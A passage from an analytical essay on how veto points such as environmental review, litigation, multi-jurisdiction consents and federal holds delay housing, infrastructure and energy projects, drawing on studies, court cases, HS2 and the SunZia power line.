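Most economists would also say that limits on building explain why some American cities became so much more expensive than others, but Louie, Mondragon and Wieland (2025) disagree in *Supply Constraints Do Not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth*.

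Their test uses the elasticity of housing supply, ψ, which is the percentage by which the number of homes grows when prices rise by 1%. Suppose households spend a fixed share of their income on housing, and a city's total income grows by Y per cent. Then, for modest changes,

price growth = Y / (1 + ψ)

growth in homes = ψY / (1 + ψ)

If income grows by 30%, a tightly constrained city with ψ = 0.5 should see prices rise by 20% and the number of homes by 10%. A permissive city with ψ = 2 should see prices rise by 10% and the number of homes by 20%.

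Louie and colleagues sorted metropolitan areas by four standard measures of how constrained their housing supply is, and compared growth from 2000 to 2020. Contrary to expectation, extra income went with as much extra growth in prices, and as much in the number of homes, in the more constrained areas as in the less constrained ones. ψ was about one in each group, which in the example would mean 15% and 15%. They found the same pattern for rents, for the period from 1980 to 2020, and for the rise in housing demand that remote work caused after 2019.

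The economist Michael Wiebe replied that total income is a bad measure of demand, because a city that blocks housing also keeps out newcomers and their incomes. In Econlib's *Never reason from a population change*, Scott Sumner compares the mistake to saying that Europeans use less petrol because they drive small cars, when fuel taxes are one reason the cars are small. Louie and colleagues answer that income per head gives the same result, and that the two equations hold whatever decides how many people move in. This seems right, but a city that makes building easier will also attract people and so raise its total income, which then reflects supply as well as demand. Louie and colleagues accept that this could bias their estimates. They argue that it would hide a real difference only if changes in how easy it is to build were more closely tied to income growth in the constrained cities, and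 they know of no reason to expect that.

The housing researcher Salim Furth makes a more damaging objection, that at any given rate of income growth, prices rose faster in the more constrained cities, even though the gap did not widen as income growth increased. In *Response to Furth (2025)*, Louie and colleagues attribute the extra growth to demand for better homes and more attractive places, which raises prices without adding to the number of homes. They may be right, but prices in constrained cities still rose more than income growth alone would predict, and the reason is still in dispute.

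Their claim is also narrower than their title suggests. They write in *Frequently Asked Questions* that supply matters, and they accept that rules almost certainly limit building in particular neighbourhoods. The standard measures may also be flawed. Soltas and Gruber doubt that indices of written rules capture what developers go through, and a site plan review looks much the same on paper whether it takes three months or three years. The finding is a good reason not to use those indices to predict where prices will rise, but it casts little doubt on the premium that Los Angeles developers pay to avoid the queue.

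Easier approval alone would not house everyone who needs a home. Among the jurisdictions Legal Planet compared, Los Angeles had the most generous by-right rules but approved affordable housing at the lowest rate. The Roosevelt Institute's *There Is No Housing Affordability Without Building More Housing* argues that people who move into new flats leave older, cheaper ones for others. That helps tenants who can nearly afford the older flats, but others will still need a subsidy. In California, subsidies pay for fewer homes because each home costs so much to build.

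## Infrastructure: environmental review and the courts

California's legislators modelled CEQA on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970. NEPA requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major project before they approve it. Unlike CEQA, it does not require them to reduce the harm, so an agency may approve a damaging project once it has properly studied the effects.

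Congress passed NEPA with very little debate. Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, note that members never discussed whether courts would review the environmental studies the act required. Yet by March 1973 opponents of federal projects had filed 363 lawsuits under the act, and judges had issued 51 injunctions, or orders to stop work.

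### Three levels of review

NEPA applies when a federal agency builds a project, helps pay for it, owns the land or has to issue a permit. A copper mine on public land in Arizona can hardly avoid federal review, while a solar farm on private land in Texas usually needs none (Adelman, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *Dispelling the Myths of Permitting Reform and Identifying Effective Pathways Forward*).

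The lightest level of review is the categorical exclusion, which covers kinds of action that an agency has already found to be normally harmless, such as putting up signs in a national park. If the agency cannot tell whether the effects will be significant, it writes an environmental assessment. *NEPA Narrowed* (Dobkin, 2025) gives the examples of a small visitor centre and a bigger car park. If the agency finds no significant impact, the review ends there, and agencies often promise changes to a project to reach that finding. Without it, the agency must prepare an environmental impact statement, the longest form of study, which new highways and offshore wind farms usually require.

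Congress's auditors roughly estimate that 95% of reviews are exclusions, nearly 5% are assessments and less than 1% are full statements. Reviews at the same level can take very different amounts of time. The Department of Energy can finish an exclusion in a day or two, while the Forest Service takes 177 days on average.

An agency starts a full environmental impact statement by publishing a notice of intent and asking the public what it should study. It then writes a draft that compares the project with alternatives, including doing nothing, and invites comments. The final statement has to respond to those comments. Finally, the agency issues a record of decision announcing what it will do, and opponents can then sue.

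### How a study became a veto point

NEPA does not mention lawsuits. Plaintiffs rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people harmed by an agency's decision ask a court to set it aside. So judges had to decide how closely to examine an environmental study. The federal appeals court in Washington gave the most influential answer in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), a case that arose from a nuclear power station on Chesapeake Bay.

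The commission, which licensed nuclear plants, had its staff prepare the environmental studies that NEPA required. But its rules let the boards that held licensing hearings ignore environmental questions unless someone raised them, so a study could accompany an application through the review without influencing anyone. The court threw out these rules. It let the commission make the final decision on how to weigh electricity against the environment, but held that judges would strictly enforce the act's procedures.

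In the same year, a court in Arkansas halted construction of the Gillham Dam because the Army Corps of Engineers had not properly assessed the alternatives. The Corps wrote a fuller statement, the court lifted the injunction in 1972, and the Corps finished the dam although its opponents still objected to it.

Since 1976 the Supreme Court has said that a judge's task is to ensure that the agency took a "hard look" at the environmental consequences. In practice, a judge asks whether the agency considered the important effects, compared reasonable alternatives and explained its reasoning. Judges usually defer to an agency's conclusions about the effects it studied, but they are much less forgiving if it left out an effect or an alternative. For example, a court can accept a debatable estimate of a road's noise but still rule against the agency because it never considered a plausible second route.

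A judge who finds a serious gap in an agency's environmental study can remand the decision, sending it back to the agency for more study, and can also cancel the approval in the meantime. Despite its name, a permanent injunction normally forbids work only until the agency has fixed its study. A preliminary injunction stops work while the case is still running. Judges once granted injunctions almost automatically when they found a violation, but Supreme Court rulings in 2008 and 2010 required plaintiffs to prove that they would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. Ruple and Race (2020), in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, counted 128 temporary orders, 118 permanent injunctions and 226 remands between 2001 and 2013.

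The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that wants to limit lawsuits over environmental reviews, traces one case in its 2025 study *The Procedural Hangover*. In 2012 the Forest Service finished its assessment of the Smokey Project, a plan to thin trees and burn undergrowth on about 7,000 acres of the Mendocino National Forest in California. An environmental group sued in September 2013 over the habitat of the northern spotted owl. In February 2017 a judge ruled that the agency had not taken a hard look at the effects on the owl, and issued an injunction. The agency supplied more analysis, the judge lifted the injunction in March 2018, and the group lost its appeal in June 2019. In 2020 the largest fire in California's history burned the entire site before the work had properly begun.

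Breakthrough accepts that nobody can know how much the thinning would have helped. The injunction lasted only 13 months out of roughly eight years, so most of the delay came from waiting for the case to end or from causes unrelated to the court.

### Writing for the judge

Agencies learned from such cases that leaving out a topic can be riskier than adding a chapter. Opponents read the draft and point out an effect or alternative the agency overlooked. The agency then adds a section, because if the final version omits the topic, the comment becomes evidence in the lawsuit. When a court does find a gap, every other agency has a reason to cover the same subject in its next study. People in the field call these defensive additions litigation-proofing.

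Bennon and Wilson collect some evidence that agencies put more work into environmental reviews when they expect opposition. In a 2010 survey, Forest Service officials often ranked the likelihood of a lawsuit and public controversy above the likely environmental impact when deciding whether a project needed a full environmental impact statement. An earlier study of the Army Corps of Engineers found that statements for controversial projects took more than twice as much effort as others, and that districts that opponents had already sued put in more work than average.

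Impact statements have grown much longer. In the summer of 1971, state highway departments drafted 423 of them, most under 15 pages. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office that NEPA created, reported in 2020 that final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages, with another 1,042 pages of appendices. The council's rules had recommended a limit of 150 pages since 1978, or 300 for unusually complex proposals. Wedeking (2025) describes a 3,600-page statement for an 88-mile oil railway in Utah. The dispute over the railway still reached the Supreme Court, which told judges in *Seven County* (2025) to defer more to agencies.

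A long environmental impact statement is not necessarily wasteful. Fifteen pages would not have been enough to compare two routes through East Tremont, and modern statements often also cover the requirements of the Endangered Species Act and the Clean Water Act. But a 1,700-page document is of little use to a resident who wants to know how close the road will come to their home.

Agencies have also responded by writing fewer statements. They completed 1,776 in 1976, 577 in 1984, and between 120 and 167 a year in the 2010s. Sponsors probably made some projects less harmful so that they could pass with a shorter assessment, which is what Congress would have wanted. They will have split other projects into smaller pieces, and some sponsors must have given up before they applied. The totals do not show how common each response was.

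### How long the studies take

Estimates of how long a review takes depend on the end point and the type of average used. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2018)* (2020) measures the time from the notice of intent to the record of decision for 1,276 statements. The council's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 statements and measures only to the final statement, but also gives the time to the record of decision for comparison.

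| Years from the notice of intent | 2010–2018 | 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| To the final statement (median) | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| To the decision (median) | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| To the decision (mean) | 4.5 | 3.8 |

Critics of NEPA tend to quote the 4.5-year average, which is raised by a few very slow reviews, including fifteen environmental impact statements that took between 13 and 14 years. The median is a better guide to the typical case, and it fell from 3.6 years for final statements issued in 2019 to 2.2 years for those issued in 2024.

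These figures leave out the work an agency does before it publishes the notice. Full statements have had a two-year deadline since 2023, which gives agencies a reason to do more of the work beforehand, so part of the recent improvement may not be real. The figures also omit reviews that agencies abandoned and any later lawsuits. But they include months when nobody worked on the study because the applicant had run out of money or changed the plan.

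Adelman and colleagues think that the procedure gets too much of the blame. They attribute much of the delay to small budgets, too few staff with the right expertise, old computer systems and policies that differ from one regional office to the next. They add that state and local rules often hold projects up more than federal ones do, and that people blame NEPA for delays that other environmental laws cause, because agencies use the NEPA study to coordinate all of them. (Two of the four authors used to defend agencies in such cases at the Department of Justice.)

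This is a good argument for hiring more biologists, but the staff shortage is partly a result of agencies trying to make their reviews withstand lawsuits. An agency that must be ready to defend 1,700 pages in court needs far more specialists than one that writes 150.

### How often opponents sue

Ruple and Race found that opponents sued over about one in 450 NEPA decisions. They divided an average of 115 lawsuits a year by about 51,000 decisions a year, a figure they estimated because no one keeps a central count. Another team's estimate of annual decisions is almost three times as high, which would make lawsuits even rarer. The number of lawsuits fell from 138 in 2001 to 96 in 2013.

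Bennon and Wilson studied 355 large transport and energy projects for which agencies had completed a full environmental impact statement between 2010 and 2018, searching legal databases for each project by name. Opponents had challenged 100 of the projects (28%) in court, and 89 of those 100 faced at least one NEPA claim.

The two results are compatible because they have different denominators. Suppose agencies complete 1,000 reviews, including ten full statements for big projects, and opponents sue over three of those ten and nothing else. They have then challenged 0.3% of all decisions but 30% of the big projects. Ruple and Race's own data also show a higher rate of litigation over full statements. They calculate that rulings on whether a statement was adequate amounted to 16.1% of final impact statements, not counting cases that the parties settled. The risk of a lawsuit is therefore negligible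 for routine work such as replacing Forest Service signs, but high enough that the sponsor of a new railway has to plan for one.

Adelman (2024), in *Permitting Reform's False Choice*, similarly found that fewer than 5% of wind and solar projects built between 2010 and 2021 had needed a comprehensive review or a project-specific permit. But court challenges were common among projects that completed a full environmental impact statement. Fraas, Joiner and colleagues (2025), in *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court*, found that nearly a third of these solar projects and half of the wind projects were challenged, while Bennon and Wilson found 64% for solar and 38% for wind. Both samples are small, so neither set of percentages is precise.

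Bennon and Wilson's breakdown by type of project also suggests a trade-off between long studies and lawsuits.

| Type of project | Number | Share sued | Average years of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 22 | 64% | 2.4 |
| Light rail | 16 | 50% | 5.1 |
| Wind | 13 | 38% | 3.6 |
| Power lines | 42 | 31% | 3.8 |
| New highways | 31 | 26% | 9.6 |
| Highway improvements | 71 | 20% | 7.1 |

They explain the difference mainly by who is paying. A private investor loses money with every month of study and would rather finish quickly and risk a lawsuit. A state highway department spends public money and can keep revising until few objections remain. If so, a low rate of lawsuits may mean that the threat of being sued already led agencies to revise their studies at length. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since highways differ from solar farms in many other ways, and solar was the only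 project type whose lawsuit rate differed by a statistically significant amount. Ruple and Race saw the same pattern across federal agencies but concluded that hurried studies invite lawsuits. They compared only eight agencies, and their result was not statistically significant.

By autumn 2022, at least four years after the final statements, 47% of the 355 projects were complete and 24% were under construction. Another 16% were still in planning, and sponsors had cancelled 14%. Projects that opponents had challenged in court were more likely to be cancelled, even after accounting for project type. This does not establish that the lawsuits caused the cancellations, because weak projects are likely to attract more opposition and are also more likely to fail even when nobody opposes them.

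### What win rates can tell

An earlier report, the Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation*, covered 387 cases that reached the federal appeals courts between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won about 80% of them, and the appeals ended an average of 4.2 years after the environmental study was published. Breakthrough concluded that the lawsuits mostly cause delay, since courts seldom make agencies change their reviews.

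Eric Biber, an environmental law professor, raised several objections on the Legal Planet blog. Many cases end in the lower courts, probably sooner than those that are appealed, so a sample of appeals exaggerates the typical delay. Settlements may give plaintiffs much of what they wanted without being counted as wins. Most importantly, the share of cases that plaintiffs win is a poor measure of how strong their complaints are, because both sides choose which cases to settle and which to fight.

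Breakthrough answered the first objection in its 2025 study by adding district court cases, which brought the total to more than 1,400. In this larger sample, the median project spent one year and seven months in court, and 26% of rulings found a legal flaw and ordered the agency to redo some of its work. Biber welcomed the better data on timing but repeated the point about win rates. The same point applies to Ruple and Race, who noted that environmental groups win more often than other plaintiffs and inferred that these groups bring only strong cases.

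Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025) adds that the threat of a lawsuit may make projects better or worse even when nobody sues. It probably improves some of them. Adelman and colleagues cite a comparison of oil and gas wells that found significantly more environmental damage from wells that used an exclusion than from wells that went through a fuller analysis, partly because piecemeal approval led companies to build more roads and drilling sites than they needed. Bennon and Wilson, who want Congress to limit what judges may review, also think that NEPA has probably been good for the American environment on balance. But no one has added up the benefits and costs of the threat for projects that never reach a court.

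### Vetoes as bargaining power

Someone who can delay a project can use that power to extract a settlement, even without wanting the project stopped. Suppose each month of delay costs a developer $2 million, and lenders will not release their money while a lawsuit is pending. A case of 19 months, about the median in Breakthrough's data, then costs $38 million even if the developer is certain to win. If there is also a 26% chance that the judge will order another year of study, the expected cost rises to about $44 million, and the developer should be willing to settle for anything less. The amount opponents can demand therefore depends on the cost of delay and need not reflect the harm the project would do to them. When several groups can each sue, their demands add up like the separate fees in the car park.

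The Century Freeway in Los Angeles was funded before NEPA existed, and the state had cleared a third of the route when residents and environmental groups won an injunction in 1972. Hardly anyone, even along the route, thought the freeway should not be built. California settled in 1979, agreeing among other things to build replacement housing that was expected to cost $300 million. The freeway's original budget was $500 million. Lawyers then argued for a decade over what the settlement meant, and the freeway opened in 1993 at a cost of about $2.2 billion.

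Not all of that money was wasted, since some of it paid for replacement housing, a late response to the clearances of the 1950s. The fourteen years between the settlement and the opening are harder to justify.

Boston's planners tried to avoid lawsuits when they put the city's elevated central highway underground, a project known as the Big Dig. According to Alan Altshuler and David Luberoff's *Mega-Projects* (2003), they signed more than 1,500 agreements to compensate for the project's effects, and these accounted for half of its cost. Altshuler and Luberoff observe that such agreements gave leverage to groups that wanted more than the repair of damage.

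### HS2 and its 8,276 consents

Britain shows that veto points can accumulate with much less involvement from judges. Opponents of HS2, a high-speed railway under construction between London and Birmingham, lost a Supreme Court case against it in 2014. Parliament granted planning permission for the route in a 2017 act, after a committee of MPs had heard well over a thousand petitions and secured changes including a longer tunnel under the Chiltern Hills.

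The act left many details for other bodies to approve. In November 2024 Jon Thompson, then chairman of HS2 Ltd, the state-owned company building the line, told a rail industry conference that the project needed 8,276 consents from other public bodies. If each consent had a 99.9% chance of being granted and any refusal stopped the project, the formula from Oakland would give the railway about a one in 4,000 chance of being built. It is still being built because a refusal usually leads to an appeal or a redesign, so the consents mostly add cost and time.

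Thompson's main example was a cover over the track beside Sheephouse Wood in Buckinghamshire, built to protect a colony of rare Bechstein's bats from the trains. It is nearly a kilometre long and costs more than £100 million. Under the 2017 act, a council could not reject the railway itself, but it could object that a structure's design should do more to preserve the local environment. The local council refused to approve the cover's design, and HS2 Ltd spent hundreds of thousands of pounds on lawyers and specialists before it won on appeal.

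Thompson blamed the wildlife regulator, Natural England, for the expense. Natural England replied that it had never required this structure, and that HS2 Ltd had identified the need for one after surveying the bats. Both accounts may be fair. British law protects bats strictly but does not specify what a railway must build, so a company that cannot risk a refusal has good reason to litigation-proof its plans by proposing something it is sure will pass.

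The cover explains little of HS2's cost. Its £100 million is about 0.2% of the 2024 estimate for the line, which was about £50 billion in 2019 prices. James Stewart's 2025 review for the government put more weight on ministers' repeated changes to the project's scope and on construction contracts that HS2 Ltd signed before the designs were ready.

### What made American projects expensive

In *Infrastructure Costs* (2019), Leah Brooks and Zachary Liscow studied why costs rose across the whole American interstate highway system. Using federal spending records from 1956 to 1993, they found that the inflation-adjusted cost of a mile of freeway more than tripled, as Bennon and Wilson report. Construction wages and material prices hardly changed in real terms, so they cannot explain the increase.

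Local income and house prices statistically account for nearly all of the rise in road-building costs, and the price of land was not the main reason. Richer places built more expensive roads, but only after 1970. Roads also had more bridges and other structures and became more winding, as if planners were steering around people who objected. Brooks and Liscow call their explanation "citizen voice", meaning that residents gained the power to demand a costlier route or design, and richer residents used it more.

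The timing fits NEPA and *Calvert Cliffs*, but it also fits everything else that changed around 1970, including other environmental laws and growing impatience with urban freeways. Richer people may have wanted quieter roads and elected politicians who provided them, without any lawsuits. Brooks and Liscow could not test some other possible causes, such as a lack of competition among builders. Liscow (2025), in *Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure*, calls NEPA a significant contributor to high costs and slow construction, but the highway study cannot separate NEPA's share from that of other causes.

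Better international comparisons are available for urban railways. The Transit Costs Project, a research group at New York University, has compared construction costs for over 900 lines and extensions in 59 countries. Only five countries pay more than the United States, and they put more than 65% of their track in tunnels, which cost more to build than surface track. The American share is 37%. Countries such as Italy and Sweden also require environmental studies of large railways but build them for much less, so the requirement alone does not explain the high American costs.

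Eric Goldwyn and colleagues compared transit lines in New York and Boston with cheaper ones in Italy, Sweden and Turkey for their final report, *Understanding Transit Infrastructure Costs in American Cities* (2023). They found several causes of high American costs that have little to do with environmental law. New York dug stations far larger than its platforms needed. Labour made up 40% to 60% of construction costs there, compared with 19% to 30% in the cheaper countries. American agencies also bought services badly and paid consultants to do work that foreign agencies did themselves.

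Weak in-house expertise makes many of the other problems worse. Boston's transit authority began extending its Green Line with only a handful of its own full-time staff overseeing the consultants. By 2015 the estimated cost had reached about $3 billion. The authority stopped the project, hired experienced managers, simplified the stations and brought the budget down to $2.3 billion.

Goldwyn and colleagues also found that American agencies often gave in to demands from city departments, utilities and neighbours for extras that the railway did not need. Legal threats make such demands harder to refuse. But an agency without its own engineers struggles to refuse even when the threat is empty, because it cannot tell which objections would survive in court or how much the alternative would cost.

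## Power lines, wind and solar: consent from every jurisdiction

A single Parliament approved HS2's route, but a company that wants to build a power line across several American states has to persuade each state, and usually some counties, landowners and federal agencies as well.

### Why a gas pipeline is easier

A company planning a gas pipeline between states applies to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate energy. If the commission approves, the company can use eminent domain, the power to buy land from an unwilling owner at a price set by a court. States can argue against the route but have no general right to refuse it. In 2021 the Supreme Court even let a pipeline company take land owned by New Jersey.

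Congress created no federal approval process for power lines when it wrote the main federal electricity law in 1935. State regulators decide whether a line may cross their state, and the company building it normally needs their approval before it can take private land. Congress made narrow exceptions in 2005 and 2021. *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* (Geman, 2026) describes a wider federal role for some interstate lines, which became law in December 2026.

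States do have some power over pipelines. New York refused the Constitution Pipeline a water-quality certificate in 2016, and its owners abandoned the project in 2020. But a state must give reasons related to water when it refuses a certificate, whereas a state deciding on a power line can consider whether its own residents need it.

The benefits of a long power line fall mostly at its ends, so the states in between often have reason to refuse it. Suppose a line is worth $60 million a year to the state with the wind farms and $90 million to the state that buys the electricity, but costs the state in between $5 million. The three states together gain $145 million a year, but regulators who answer to the middle state should refuse. The developer could easily afford to compensate one objector. But if 20 counties can each refuse, any one of them can block the whole line, since a line with a one-mile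 gap is useless, and they are in a similar position to the permit sellers at the car park.

Missouri's regulators faced roughly this choice over Grain Belt Express, a planned power line from Kansas wind farms to Illinois and states farther east. They rejected it in 2015 because they thought the burden on landowners outweighed the benefit to Missouri. They rejected it again in 2017, after a state court ruled in another case that a power line needed consent from every county it crossed. Missouri's Supreme Court removed that obstacle in 2018, and the regulators approved the line in 2019. By then, some Missouri towns had arranged to buy part of the power.

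### SunZia, 2008 to 2026

SunZia, a 550-mile line from central New Mexico to south-central Arizona, did get built. It carries electricity from a 3,650-megawatt wind farm, and about two thirds of the power goes to California. *Biggest Ever US Clean Energy Project is Complete After Nearly Two Decades* (Groom, 2026) reports that development began in 2008 and that the $11 billion project was fully operational in June 2026. The most detailed chronology is *U.S. Senator Martin Heinrich's Work to Deliver on the Promise*, from the senator's office. It gives Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, a leading part in most events, but also records what each agency did.

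Permitting for the SunZia power line began in 2009. The line crossed public land, so the Bureau of Land Management could refuse it a right of way and had to complete an environmental impact statement before deciding. In 2011 the Obama administration chose it as one of seven power lines for faster federal review.

The Department of Defense had no licence to grant, but its objections carried great weight because the route ran near White Sands Missile Range. In May 2011 the department accepted the bureau's preferred route on condition that part of it moved north. The missile range kept pressing for other routes, and a year later, after the bureau had published its draft statement, the department sided with the range. The bureau finished its study in June 2013. A military research laboratory looked for ways to reduce the interference with missile tests, and in May 2014 the two sides agreed that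 the developer would bury five miles of the line. The bureau approved the project in January 2015. WECC, which oversees the reliability of the western grid, dates the right-of-way agreement to September 2016.

New Mexico's Public Regulation Commission could also stop the line. In September 2018 it dismissed the application because the developer had not specified the route precisely enough. (The senator's office gives the year as 2017, but links to a newspaper report from September 2018.) In December 2020 the developer proposed a new route, farther from the missile range and along existing power lines through a wildlife refuge. Regulators in New Mexico and Arizona approved the changes, but the bureau had to study them too. It published a new draft statement in April 2022 and approved the new route in May 2023. Construction started that September.

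Opponents could still sue, and Native American tribes and conservation groups did so in January 2024 over the line's route through the San Pedro valley in Arizona, which the Miami Herald describes as important for migrating birds. A judge refused to halt the work. An appeals court revived the case in May 2025, too late to change the route much.

Heinrich told Reuters that it should be possible to reach the right answer in "five, six years, not 17". The Bureau of Land Management first approved the project within six years. Most of the remaining time passed because that approval did not settle the route, and a change that satisfied one agency reopened the question at another. A change of ownership also contributed to the delay.

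The extra years produced a better route. It disturbed less new land, and the developer moved the line after studying sandhill cranes, lit it so that birds could see it, and gave the refuge an old farm with its water rights. But Heinrich didn't bring conservation groups into the talks until 2018, three years after the first federal approval, so much of this improvement could probably have come sooner.

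### Counties and their reasons

A wind or solar farm usually sits within one state, where the main obstacle is often the county. The Regulatory Assistance Project found that 37 states let local authorities set the standards for where these projects can be built. *Opposition to Renewable Energy Facilities in the United States* (Webb and Norman 2026), the latest annual count by Columbia University's Sabin Center, found at least 888 state and local restrictions by the end of 2025 and 567 projects that had met significant local opposition. Local governments had adopted 865 of the restrictions. Of the total, 416 applied only to wind, 294 only to solar and 123 to both.

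Many restrictions limit wind turbines without explicitly banning them. A common one is the setback, a minimum distance between a turbine and a house or property line. Suppose a farmer owns a square plot, one mile on each side, and the county requires turbines to stand at least a quarter of a mile from its edge. Turbines can then stand only on the middle quarter of the land. If the county raises the setback to half a mile, only the centre point is left. No project can meet that requirement, so officials don't have to refuse a permit to stop one.

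The count is an imperfect measure of how much local restrictions matter, because it gives a strict limit in a windless county the same weight as one in a windy county. The Sabin Center's *Widespread Local Opposition, Often Driven by Misinformation, Continues to Hamper Renewable Energy* attributes part of the increase since the previous edition to better data collection, and reports signs that counties are adopting new restrictions more slowly. The centre's researchers are not neutral, since they also help residents who support renewable projects find free lawyers, but they acknowledge that many facilities go ahead without trouble.

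They blame much of the opposition on false claims, which fossil fuel companies and their supporters often spread. Some claims about wind turbines are false, but residents also have sound reasons to want a say. They will live with the noise and the changed view for decades, while most of the electricity goes elsewhere. A rural county has few votes in a state legislature, so local government may be the only level at which its residents can win. Farmers disagree with one another, as Everhart (2026) explains in *State Siting of Renewable Energy*. Some want to lease land to developers and would welcome state rules that make this easier. Others fear that state officials would let solar farms take over prime farmland. A county ban protects the second group's way of life but prevents the first from earning income from leases.

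This system handles climate change poorly. Neighbours can point to a damaged view or bird habitat, and the law often lets someone sue over the habitat, but the people who benefit from lower emissions live all over the world, and many are not yet born. Environmental review also applies mainly to new projects, so an old gas plant can usually keep running without a new study, while the wind farm that would replace it has to go through review.

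At 35% of its theoretical maximum output, the SunZia wind farm would generate about 11 million megawatt-hours a year. Gas plants emit roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so replacing their output with this wind power would avoid about 4.5 million tonnes a year. Had construction followed the 2015 approval and finished in 2018, the extra eight years of operation would have avoided about 36 million tonnes. That is an upper estimate of the emissions caused by the later reviews, since the owners might not have found customers or loans so early. Laws that Congress passed to protect the environment contributed to the delay, and the reviews they required had no way to count the emissions caused by delay.

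### Why a queue is not a veto

Even a project with every permit has to wait for a connection to the grid. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures published in July 2026 and reported by the American Public Power Association, projects with a combined capacity of 2,061 gigawatts were waiting at the end of 2025. That was 10% less than a year earlier, but still far more than the capacity of all the power stations now operating in the United States. Of the capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2020, they had brought 13% into operation by the end of 2025 and withdrawn 75%. The median wait for a connection agreement was well over three years.

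Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025) explains that grid operators study what new equipment each project would need and assign the cost. A developer who accepts the cost can normally connect. The operator does not decide which projects should be built, so the 75% are not refusals. The obstacles are full wires and a shortage of engineers to do the studies.

Developers make this worse because they often learn the price only by joining the queue, so they apply for more sites than they intend to use. Suppose ten projects share a $100 million upgrade at $10 million each. If four withdraw and the rest still need it, each of the six owes nearly $17 million, and some of them may leave too. The operator then has to redo the studies. More engineers, higher deposits and more lines would all shorten the wait. Removing somebody's right to object would not help directly, but it might help indirectly, because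 a state that blocks a power line leaves more projects competing for the existing ones. Data centres' growing demand for electricity makes the shortage more costly.

About 40% of the contested projects in the Sabin Center's data were cancelled, but that figure alone does not show that opponents caused the cancellations, because developers also withdraw much of the capacity in the queue. The two groups are not directly comparable, since many queue applications are speculative.

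### One strong veto

If one county rejects a project, the developer can try another. Going elsewhere is much harder when the federal government refuses, as wind developers found in 2025 and 2026.

In January 2025, President Trump ordered a halt to new federal approvals for wind power. A judge in Massachusetts threw out the agencies' moratorium that December, LexBlog reports. The Interior Department dropped its appeal in June 2026, according to *States claim victory as Trump admin ends wind court fight* (Farah and Clark, 2026).

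The administration also stopped wind farms that already had permits. In 2025 it halted work on Empire Wind, off New York, and then on Revolution Wind, a $6.2 billion project off New England that was 80% complete. Empire Wind resumed after about a month. Judge Royce Lamberth let Revolution Wind resume in September. He described the order as "the height of arbitrary and capricious action" (Brown, *Federal judge allows work to continue on New England offshore wind farm*).

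On 22 December the Interior Department suspended all five offshore wind farms then under construction in the Atlantic, citing classified reports about national security. One developer told a court that the government would not share more information about the risks, according to Utility Dive. All five sued, and by 2 February 2026 judges had let all five resume construction while the cases continued. In Revolution Wind's case, Lamberth noted that officials had waited a month to act on the supposedly urgent report and had not explained how stopping construction would reduce the danger, according to Mondaq's *Court lifts stop work orders for three paused offshore wind projects*.

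On land, the government blocked projects without refusing any of them. Developers must notify the Federal Aviation Administration of any structure over 200 feet tall, including large wind turbines. The agency cannot declare a turbine safe until the Defense Department has checked it for risks to national security. Without that declaration, a developer may struggle to get insurance, loans or local approval, even though neither step is formally a building permit.

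In *Renewable Northwest v. Hegseth* (2026), Judge Karin Immergut described how the reviews stopped. In August 2025 the Defense Department stopped signing agreements its staff had already negotiated with developers. It stopped sending out draft agreements in December and cancelled the remaining negotiations in April 2026. On 7 May it issued a memo suspending work on projects whose moving parts confuse radar; the only energy projects this covers are wind turbines.

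The department said that turbine blades produce strong false signals that could hide a small drone, and that the wars in Ukraine and Iran had shown how much damage cheap drones can do. The concern is serious, but Congress had already told the department how to handle such concerns, giving it 75 days for a preliminary review and requiring it to demonstrate the harm a project would do. The department's own rules allowed 90 days for negotiations. On 6 August the judge ordered it to restart reviews nationwide and report every 30 days. The department could still object to individual wind farms.

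Those deadlines had little effect before. The department admitted that negotiations had historically taken an average of 512 days. Developers tolerated the delays while the process was predictable, and sued only when it stopped. Even the court order took months to change much. In September, the administration blamed continuing delays on a "new analytical methodology", according to Heatmap News' *Trump Keeps Wind Farms Waiting Despite Court Ruling* (2026). In November, with about 400 projects waiting, an official blamed a lack of staff (DiGangi, *Around 400 onshore wind projects await DOD action, official tells court*, 2026). By early December, the department had endorsed about 33 agreements and cleared another 77 projects, according to a Reuters report cited in Sinclair's *Wind Projects Released from Pentagon Freeze* (2026).

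Suppose 100 counties each review one wind farm and each has a 20% chance of refusing. About 80 wind farms get built. If one federal office reviews all 100 and has a 20% chance of turning hostile to wind power, the average is still 80, but one time in five none get built. An investor can spread money across counties, but not across federal governments. The risk is worse if the office can stop a project after the developer has spent billions.

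A single authority can also get lines built quickly when it wants to. Texas runs most of its own grid, so one state commission could plan and approve about 3,600 miles of new lines to the state's windy western plains and spread the cost across customers statewide. Utilities finished the lines in early 2014, less than six years after the commission chose the plan. SunZia is less than a sixth of that length and took three times as many years.

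The offshore and onshore developers both relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, the same law that opponents of highways and dams use. The new permitting law makes it harder for officials to revoke a permit. If they revoke one anyway, the developer will still have to go to court.

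## Nuclear power: a safety rule with no stopping point

While the Defense Department checks wind farms mainly for their effect on radar, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checks almost every part of a nuclear reactor, because a bad enough accident could kill many people and empty a region for decades. The NRC is the closest precedent for what some people want for the most capable AI models, an expert regulator charged with preventing a catastrophe. American reactors have a very good safety record, but American companies have built hardly any since the 1980s. Economists and engineers still disagree about how much the NRC is responsible for either.

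### Two licences for one plant

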